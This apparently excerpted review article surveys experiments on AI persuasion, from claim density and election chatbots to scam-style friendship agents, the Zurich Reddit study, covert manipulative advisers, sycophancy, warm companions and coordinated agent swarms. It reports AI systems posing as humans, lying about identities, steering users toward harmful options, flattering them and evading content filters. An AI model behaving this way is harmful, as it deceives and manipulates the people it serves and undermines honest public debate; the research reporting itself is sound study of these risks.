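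1. A persuader that writes more and faster can fit in more claims. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed.
2. Listeners notice the loss of information most. Their ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, each fell by about 12 points when it was slower. Their enjoyment, and their sense that it understood them, fell by only about half as much.
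3. More claims go with larger changes of attitude. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89).

The last step is a correlation, so it does not establish the cause. Nobody set the number of claims directly. The slowing changed the message length, the waiting time and the number of claims together, and the 13 groups also differed in other ways. An experiment could isolate the effect of the number of claims by having one AI make ten claims and another make thirty, in messages of the same length and at the same speed.

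Even if the number of claims is the cause, it could work in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or the listener might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. An official who gives up on trams after hearing thirty objections may have been convinced by one of them, or may have been swayed by the number without weighing any.

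The slowed AI fits the explanation rather badly. It made about 12 claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made between four and five, judging by the reported increase. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters, but it tied with them. In one of the researchers' analyses, which adjusts for the number of claims and includes the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, although this could be chance. Perhaps waiting a minute and a half for a short reply is annoying, or debaters choose better claims.

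Slowing the AI also raised listeners' ratings of how human it seemed by 7.5 points. That may matter because people argue differently with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as hard to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying.

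The listeners in Hackenburg's experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but a message of nearly 300 words in under a second strongly suggests an AI. Some listeners may have guessed this and stopped arguing. If so, the slowed AI was less persuasive partly because it passed for a person. This is conjecture, since the researchers did not ask listeners to guess. They do suggest that long, rapid messages may leave listeners less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

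People may also listen to AI because they think it is neutral. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to an opposing message if they believed it came from an AI. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT spent three rounds arguing against people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

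### Training, instructions and personal data

Some AI systems persuade much better than others, partly because of factors that developers and users control. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested these factors in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, using a series of AI Security Institute experiments with about 77,000 participants. The table shows the main gains in persuasion and the persuasive effect without each change.

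| Change to the AI | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, openly available models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
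| Information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Companies turn a language model into a chatbot through further training, called post-training. The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 past conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked the one to send. This raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine. The Llama model then did at least as well as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate the most successful conversations added almost nothing.

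A persuader therefore doesn't need the largest model. But the evidence that post-training matters more than size comes partly from one comparison between two versions of GPT-4o, and only OpenAI knows what it changed between them. The reply-picking method also helped the companies' own models very little, perhaps because their drafts were too similar.

Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, which may be surprising given how much people worry about tailored propaganda. The models received the listener's starting attitude and their reasons for it, and some versions also used nine facts such as age, gender and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than one generic message. Every chatbot can adapt to what the listener writes, so a few extra facts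 may add little. Neither study tested an assistant that the listener had already used for two years.

The two studies differ on the value of conversation. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction, whereas in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The messages alone moved readers by six or seven points, so conversation added about three. A small sample can easily miss a gain of that size, so the larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives better evidence.

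The researchers tested eight strategies by writing them into the models' instructions, and the one calling for facts and evidence did best. Moral reframing, which restates a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out and listens to the other person's experiences. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

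Newer models do not all respond in this way to the instruction to use information. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested it on seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. They measured how much each model raised the share of people who supported the AI's side, compared with a control group. GPT-5 raised that share by 20.4 percentage points when simply told to persuade, but by 11.0 when told to use information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it by 17.4 points with the plain instruction and 20.3 with the instruction to use information.

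The same team had another model rate how heavily each conversation relied on ten strategies. Heavier use of sources and numbers had no detectable link to attitude change. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link. The strategies were not assigned at random, so a persuader may suggest a phone call because the listener is already changing their mind. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was rather than how many claims were made. The reversal for GPT-5, however, came from random assignment, and it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more facts persuade more.

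### Candidates, ballot measures and advertisements

People have usually thought more about a presidential candidate than about a detail of housing policy, so their views on the candidate should be harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

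Support for the AI's candidate rose by around two to three points out of 100. The AI was more persuasive with people who had opposed its candidate than with those who already agreed, and more persuasive when it argued about policy than about personality. In Massachusetts, where the AI argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. The team also ran experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that opposition voters shifted by ten percentage points or more in many cases across the *Nature* experiments and the 2025 series by Hackenburg and colleagues.

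The contrast within the United States fits the idea that people's minds are harder to change on familiar subjects. Most Americans had known about Trump for decades, but few probably had a settled view on psychedelics. The contrast could also reflect party loyalty, which matters less in a ballot measure on drugs.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because attitude scales don't measure votes. Chen and colleagues made a closer comparison by showing some participants a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees of state residents, while conversations with AI raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

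The AI models shifted opinion 13.6 percentage points against a minimum wage increase. The advertisement for that side failed to play, so the team estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a figure from an earlier experiment for differences between the participants.

These comparisons are a fair test of the advertisements as products, but not of how well each method persuades for the time it takes. People in the AI groups typically had seven turns of conversation and read more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the others watched a video lasting a minute at most. A campaign can show a short video to someone who never asked for it, but getting the same person to chat about college fees is much harder outside a paid survey. The team's earlier experiment, with an older model, had found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertising, whereas all four models in the new comparison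 did better than the advertisements.

### True claims and false ones

If AI persuades by supplying information, it matters whether the information is correct. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners could hardly tell. An automated system checked the persuaders' claims against the web, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally linked to changes in attitude.

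These listeners resemble the judge who overestimates the prosecutor's test. They accept sound and unsound claims at roughly the same rate, and they have a few minutes to consider dozens of them. Listeners with reference sources and a few hours to check the claims might do better, but few conversations allow for that.

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a version of Llama told to make up information was no more persuasive than a version told to use facts. However, this was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

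Asking models for more facts also produces more errors. Across the 2025 series, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. Accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent for the later version of GPT-4o when it was told to give information, and from 70 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move listeners by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which between six and seven (nearly 30 per cent) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

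The election chatbots in the *Nature* experiments had instructions to stick to facts but still made errors, and those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more of them in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is itself uneven. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes fact-heavy chatbots as "prone to lying", which is misleading if lying means trying to cause a false belief. A listener ends up with the same false belief whether the chatbot lies or makes a mistake, but telling a chatbot to be honest won't correct a mistake it can't detect.

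Persuasive AI can be at least as accurate as people. In the contest with human experts, some models made a larger share of accurate claims than the human groups did, while others made a far smaller share. Listeners cannot tell the difference, so accuracy depends mostly on whoever trains and instructs the model.

### Petitions and donations

People can agree with a cause without acting on it, so researchers have also tested whether AI can change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI conversations to encourage 14,779 people to take steps such as signing real petitions and giving to charity. The AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on actions. Providing information again changed attitudes but had no detectable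 effect on what people did.

This makes it harder to predict behaviour from an attitude scale. It also means that claim density may not explain how AI gets people to act, even if it explains how AI wins arguments. The official in the tram example might need to see a long list of cost overruns before turning against the project, but a ready-made email could be enough to get them to cancel it.

The fourth experiment with expert persuaders compared AI with canvassers at raising donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in the earlier study of political actions.

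Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7 per cent of the bonus. The AI persuaded six percentage points more people to give something, and those who gave also donated more.

Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how each had tried to persuade them. The differences were largest on questions about planning how to give and about moving from small commitments to larger ones. Researchers can learn little from this consistent lead about which technique worked, because people who have just been generous may remember the whole conversation favourably.

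The participants gave away real money, which is stronger evidence of persuasion than a change in how they rated their views on a scale. But they gave at most £1, from a bonus they had only just received, and none of them had to set up a monthly payment from their own account. Canvassers also usually talk to people in person, where they can smile and a donor may find it awkward to walk away. The experiment shows that the AI was better at raising small sums by text, but it did not test larger donations or in-person canvassing.

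### What remains after months

Most of the effect fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to the listeners from all four experiments, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated their attitudes again, five to ten months later (median ten). Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

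The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months, when participants received another £1 and chose again. This may not matter to a charity, which keeps the first donation, but a campaign that talks to voters in January about a November election would lose most of what it gained.

In earlier experiments, the effect was measured again after one month. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 series, and about a third remained in the *Nature* experiments. Together with the later follow-up, these figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect of 12.9 points shrank by 60 per cent every month, only about 0.1 points would remain after five months, much less than the 1.9 the researchers found. But the experiments used different models and topics, so this gives only a rough idea of how fast the effect fades.

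The small effect that remained after most of a year suggests that participants had not only been trying to please the researchers, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for so long. It also counts against the idea that AI persuades only by overwhelming people. If it did, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', because psychologists have found that attitudes people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. It did not fade faster, as 14 per cent of it remained, compared with 5 per cent of the humans' effect. The human figure is too uncertain to say that the AI's effect lasted better.

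All these figures measure the effect that remains after one or a few short conversations, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. Repeated contact could renew the effect before it fades, or people could tire of hearing the same case. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility, since its participants stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated AI arguments. Those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

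## Influence through trust, deception and dependence

People who trust an AI are more easily persuaded by its arguments, and they may also do what it asks without being given an argument. An AI can befriend a person, pretend to be someone else, exploit the person's emotions, flatter them, or become the adviser they turn to first. The table shows how an AI instructed to stop the tram line could use each method on the city official.

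| Method | What the system needs to know | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Building trust | The official's routine, worries and earlier conversations | Chats for weeks about other things, then asks a favour |
| False identity | Whom the official would believe about trams | Poses as a shopkeeper whose street a tram project ruined |
| Emotional pressure | What the official fears or feels guilty about | Describes a child hurt at a tram crossing and asks who would be to blame |
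| Flattery | What the official already thinks | Agrees with every doubt about trams and praises the judgement behind it |
| Becoming the default adviser | The right answer to most of the official's questions | Helps reliably for months, then slants the few answers that matter |

The system can learn much of this just by talking to the official. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that a language model can ask questions, store the answers, and hold back an argument until it knows enough to present it well.

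### A week of friendly messages

In a romance-baiting scam, often called "pig butchering", a fraudster befriends a stranger online, spends weeks or months gaining their trust, and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from such operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding targets and gaining their trust by text. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

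The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. One partner was a university employee with six hours' training, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished.

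The agent had an invented life story, a summary of each earlier day's chat and the latest 20 messages. Extra software broke its replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, and restarted the conversation after long silences. Some participants briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. When the agent forgot someone's name, apologising for being forgetful was enough.

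Participants trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = 0.007), most clearly in emotional trust and feeling connected. They also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). They sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent (about ten people) and the human 18 per cent (about four). The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so a few participants may have preferred the productivity app. Participants also trusted the AI more, but with so few people it is hard to tell whether the extra trust caused the extra installations.

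The human partners also lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, and installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a convincing friendship for a week, but weaker evidence that it is better than people at exploiting one.

Two obvious safeguards failed. The researchers gave three companies' models the agent's instructions and asked each model five plain questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from an AI. Three content filters also correctly identified none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, because the messages in this phase of the scam are friendly and contain nothing objectionable.

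### Invented people on Reddit

The agent in the scam study needed a believable life story. A false identity can also serve as evidence for an opinion. For example, a reader may give more weight to a view about sexual violence if the writer claims to have survived it.

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and can award a "delta" to commenters who succeed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. Their accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

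The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three versions of the AI. One saw only the post, and won deltas with 17 per cent of its comments. A personalised version also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. It won deltas with 18 per cent. A third version, with extra training on comments that had won deltas, won them with 9 per cent. The rate for human comments was 3 per cent. The personalised version's success rate put it in the 99th percentile of regular users and the 98th percentile of those who had already earned many deltas.

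These percentiles are weak evidence of how persuasive AI is, partly because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If people who disliked the replies deleted their posts more often, the reported success rate is too high. In the extreme case where nobody who deleted a post had changed their mind, and deletions were spread evenly, the 18 per cent rate would fall to about 8 per cent.

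The AI also had help that few commenters have. It wrote 16 drafts of each reply, another model picked the best in a knockout contest, and a researcher checked the result before it was posted. The percentile therefore describes the whole procedure. Deltas are also awarded publicly by people who asked to be challenged, and the summary reports no later check on whether their change of mind lasted.

The researchers also did not compare comments that used an invented history with comments that did not, so nobody can tell how much the lies contributed. The inferred personal details added about one percentage point, in line with the small effect of personal data in the laboratory.

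The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", and others asked whether members could still trust that they were debating with people. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the moderators also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised messages without a new ethics review. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. Their university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It considered the risks minimal and declined to block publication, but the researchers abandoned the study.

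Linch finds the percentile less interesting than how easily the AI lied, and thinks the unethical design makes the experiment more realistic, since real manipulators won't follow ethical rules. That is a fair defence of the experiment's realism, but it doesn't fix the problems with its numbers. The researchers report that no forum member suggested AI might have written the comments, which may be the experiment's most useful finding. The false histories also got past the researchers, who had read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

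### Advisers with a hidden aim

An AI adviser can mislead people without inventing a life story, because people who ask for help usually assume that the adviser is on their side. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) tested this with 233 people who discussed financial or emotional decisions, such as a purchase or a quarrel, with an AI. Some had a neutral adviser, while others had one that secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful option.

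In the financial decisions, 62 per cent of those with the manipulative adviser moved towards harmful options, compared with 36 per cent of those with the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. A third adviser with the same secret aim also used established psychological tactics, but it did no better, at 60 and 42 per cent. The participants had never used these advisers before, so an assistant with a long record of good advice might sway people even more. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, likewise warn that people who ask AI for practical and personal advice can be subtly steered towards hidden incentives.

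Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found much the same about tactics in a far larger test, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and told it either to use tactics such as guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency, or not to deceive or invent anything. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one manipulative tactic under the first instruction, compared with 8.8 per cent under the second. Yet the model usually had about the same effect on participants under both instructions.

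Emotional pressure may have backfired. People changed their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and changed their beliefs more where it disparaged other people or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Still, they give little support to the idea that frightening people is an easy way to influence them.

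The effects on beliefs and on behaviour differed by subject. The table compares the chatbots with the control group's slanted information cards.

| Subject | Beliefs | Agreeing to a further step | Committing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Chatbots changed more | More people willing to sign a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Finance | Chatbots changed more | No clear difference in asking for a financial adviser | More people invested a bonus |
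| Health | Mixed | No clear difference in asking for a health adviser | No clear difference in paying for a supplement |

An AI that changes what people think about a policy may therefore get signatures but no money. Conversely, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs about health and policy less than other participants did, but were more willing to act.

The health results also show that manipulation can fail. In that domain, the version of the model without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training kept it close to its script. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users, and this made them harder for the model to match.

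### Telling people they are right

Flattery takes less knowledge than any other method, since users supply their own side of the story. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts about quarrels in which forum members had blamed the poster. The models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

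To see how this affects people, the researchers asked 800 participants to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Half talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as commercial ones do, and half to a more critical one. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, than those with the critical one. Because the study compared two chatbots, part of the difference may come from the critical one making people more conciliatory.

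Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation in the 2025 preprint of their paper. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so a user could come away with a one-sided picture even if nothing in the reply was false.

Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. In a related experiment, flattering replies had the same effect whether participants believed that an AI or a person had written them, so labelling replies as AI-written would probably not weaken it. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. The researchers measured only judgements and intentions, and did not follow participants to see who apologised.

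### Companions people want more and like less

Many people now talk to AI for company, and repeated conversations can affect them in ways that a single one could not. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two month-long trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal numbers to make it colder or warmer. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed personal experiences and showed interest in the user.

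At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, the lead had shrunk to four points. But their attachment grew. People were about six points sadder on average when conversations with a warm version ended, and their sadness increased over the month. They became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and the warmest version put some people off.

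Giving the AI a memory of earlier chats had no detectable effect on how much people liked it. Warm versions seemed to people to remember more, even without that memory.

The researchers sorted participants by how their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting from it changed over the month.

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and missed it more | 45.2% |
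| Liked it less but missed it more | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and missed it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more but missed it less | 13.8% |

Kirk and colleagues treat it as a sign of dependence when people like the AI less but miss it more. But this pattern also appeared among people who used cold versions. Warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if they also talked about emotional topics. Most of the 23 per cent who showed the pattern would therefore have done so without the warmth.

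The trial also measured behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. Of those who had talked to it all month, 44 per cent did so, and this group was about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once. Warm versions of the AI made people sadder to leave but did not get more goodbyes than cold ones on average.

After a month, the warm versions had not improved people's emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional subjects ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, though, and a companion that made people happier might be worth becoming attached to.

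Evidence on companion apps is mixed. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. But in another experiment, daily texting with a human peer worked better.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. Using chatbots for companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being, though the survey can't rule out other causes. Of the 439 users who answered again about a year later, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

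For a few people, the effects on behaviour may be large. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one woman reported taking her medication more regularly because her AI partner nudged her. A man whose AI partner suggested other ways of coping with stress had stopped both his medication and his therapy. Two interviews are too few to show how common such changes are, but both concern decisions that matter more than those about a petition or a free app.

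### Influence that nobody planned

The AI partners in those interviews may have had no aim beyond being good company. Jones and Bergen describe three ways in which a language model can come to act as if it meant to influence people. It may imitate persuasive writing in its training text, follow an instruction to persuade, or repeat behaviour that its developers rewarded. The scam agent had instructions, but a popular chatbot can become manipulative through reward alone:

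1. Developers show people pairs of replies from short conversations and ask which they prefer.
2. Training makes the preferred type of reply more common.
3. People tend to prefer replies that are warm or take their side, so the model becomes warmer and more flattering.
4. Users return more often, so the company has little commercial reason to reverse the change.

No experiment has traced this whole sequence in a commercial product, but there is evidence for parts of it. Cheng and colleagues showed that people prefer the flattering model and want to return to it. Kirk and colleagues scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale and found that it rose by almost one point a year. The typical 2025 model was more than halfway to the level that produced the most attachment in their trial.

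*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) hypothesises that the training that makes assistants useful may also give them qualities that bypass people's normal checks on what they hear. If this conjecture is right, an assistant could mislead people without flattery, falsehood or any intention to deceive.

When companies collect ratings could affect how much more engaging a warm chatbot appears than a cold one. Over the month of the trial, the colder versions became more appealing to people and the warmer ones less so, though people found both equally helpful throughout. A developer who asked users after a month would still find the warm chatbot more engaging, but the gap would be less than half as large as after the first conversation.

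## How coordinated agents create false agreement

A companion or an adviser gains influence because a person comes to trust it, whereas a swarm can influence people who don't trust any particular account, because so many accounts seem to agree. The official in the tram example could have dismissed any one of the thousand complaining neighbours, but together they seemed to represent public opinion in the city.

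### What a swarm would have to do

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues defined malicious swarms in *Science* in January 2026. The tram accounts meet that definition if they keep the same identities over time, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

Older bot networks repeated the same text on a rigid schedule, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly for coincidence. A swarm with all five properties would be much harder to find that way. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues treat such properties as matters of degree, and put more weight on whether the agents can divide tasks and change tactics among themselves.

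The *Science* article also describes five capabilities, mostly as things that swarms "could" or "may" do.

| Capability | What it would allow | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible coordination | One operator runs thousands of personas, which adapt locally and synchronise from time to time | Simulations only |
| Mapping communities | Agents find receptive groups and fit their messages to each group's beliefs | Mapping tools exist, but their use by a swarm is a projection |
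| Passing as human | Realistic photos, local slang and irregular posting times get past detectors | Good for individual accounts, as on Reddit, but a projection for thousands that coordinate |
| Self-improvement | Agents run millions of small tests and copy whatever works | Projection |
| Constant presence | Agents stay in a community for years and slowly change how it talks | Projection |

Some parts of a coordinated campaign are already cheap. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small language models on ordinary hardware wrote short political messages in the voice of a given persona, though nobody has tested such models in a coordinated campaign. Models are much weaker in many African languages than in English, so an agent posing as a neighbour may make mistakes that a real neighbour would notice. But the software that platforms use to detect fakes is weaker in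 those languages too, so their speakers may not be any safer.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call the harms they predict "conditional claims". They expect swarms to do the most damage where platforms reward attention and rarely check who is speaking, and less where people move to smaller communities or rely on verified news outlets.

A campaign could also create false agreement with real people. In what researchers call "cyborg" propaganda, people post messages that a central system has drafted for them, each in slightly different words. They may even believe what they post, but a reader who assumes they are speaking independently is mistaken.

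### Why agreement persuades

Psychologists distinguish two ways a group can change someone's mind. Informational influence means taking other people's agreement as evidence about the world. The official may reason that so many residents must know something about their own streets. Normative influence means going along with others to fit in or avoid disapproval. The official may not want to be alone in liking trams.

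Informational influence can be perfectly rational, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much it depends on independence. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the tram would ruin local shops, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Ten residents then say that it would. Each of them is 1.5 times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each independent voice:

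1/4 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4, or a probability of 94 per cent

If all ten are repeating one source, the official should multiply only once:

1/4 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a probability of 27 per cent

No single voice is very persuasive, and it would take four independent ones to raise the official's confidence above 50 per cent. The adviser's accusers in the earlier example each gave strong evidence, but a swarm can use weak evidence because it can supply as many voices as needed.

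A more suspicious official would also consider how often ten people agree independently. Suppose that 60 per cent of residents would complain if the claim were true and 40 per cent if it were false, a ratio of 1.5. Ten real residents would then all complain about six times in a thousand if the claim were true, and about once in ten thousand if it were false. A swarm would produce ten complaints every time, whether or not the claim was true. Because real unanimity is so rare, even if only one discussion in a hundred comes from a swarm, swarms will account for nearly nine in ten of the unanimous discussions. Ten complaints should then raise the official's estimate of the probability that the claim is true from 20 per cent to only 28 per cent.

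A clever operator would therefore include some disagreement. In the same example, seven complaints and three defences of the tram would still move a trusting official's estimate to 56 per cent, and look far more natural than ten complaints.

Suspicion also harms honest residents. Ten people who independently agree get the same 28 per cent as a swarm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that crowds can outperform experts only when their members judge independently, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it teaches people to distrust everyone. Users may also start to accuse real opponents of being bots. A swarm could therefore make people worse informed even if nobody believed its posts.

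Normative influence can work even when people know the accounts aren't independent. An official who knows that one operator runs ten accounts has no reason to believe them, but may still find it unpleasant to read ten hostile messages every morning. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect swarms to harass politicians, journalists and academics, who may withdraw from public life before anyone has established that the anger was fake. Each person who goes quiet makes the remaining agreement look more complete.

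### Groups of agents in the laboratory

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people answered an easy visual question after everyone else in the group had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gives the figure as 37 per cent, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives it as 32. Researchers have begun to test whether a group of AI agents has a similar effect on people.

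Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. All the groups heard the same arguments, either from a single agent or from three or five agents taking turns. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the number of agents and how they behaved together.

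When three agents disagreed with participants, the participants' opinions moved towards the agents' view by about half a point on a six-point scale. With a single agent, they moved very slightly away. Five agents had no more effect than three. The greater effect of multiple agents appeared on only one of the two topics, and each group had only about 30 people.

Song and colleagues suggest that some participants rejected the arguments of five opposing agents because facing five felt like a threat to their freedom to decide. The researchers did not measure this reaction, and some of their evidence conflicts with this explanation. When participants were asked how the agents had influenced them, 37 per cent of those who faced five opposing agents described some change of opinion, compared with 29 per cent of those who faced three and 18 per cent of those who faced one. Some people may have moved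 towards the five agents' view while others moved away from it, but the groups are too small to be sure.

More agents created more pressure to agree. When asked directly, one person in the single-agent group mentioned feeling pressure, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant described the agents as a clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". However, participants recalled that the agent hosting the discussion had pointed out that the others all agreed. A swarm on a forum might have no such host, although a count of likes could also show users that others agree.

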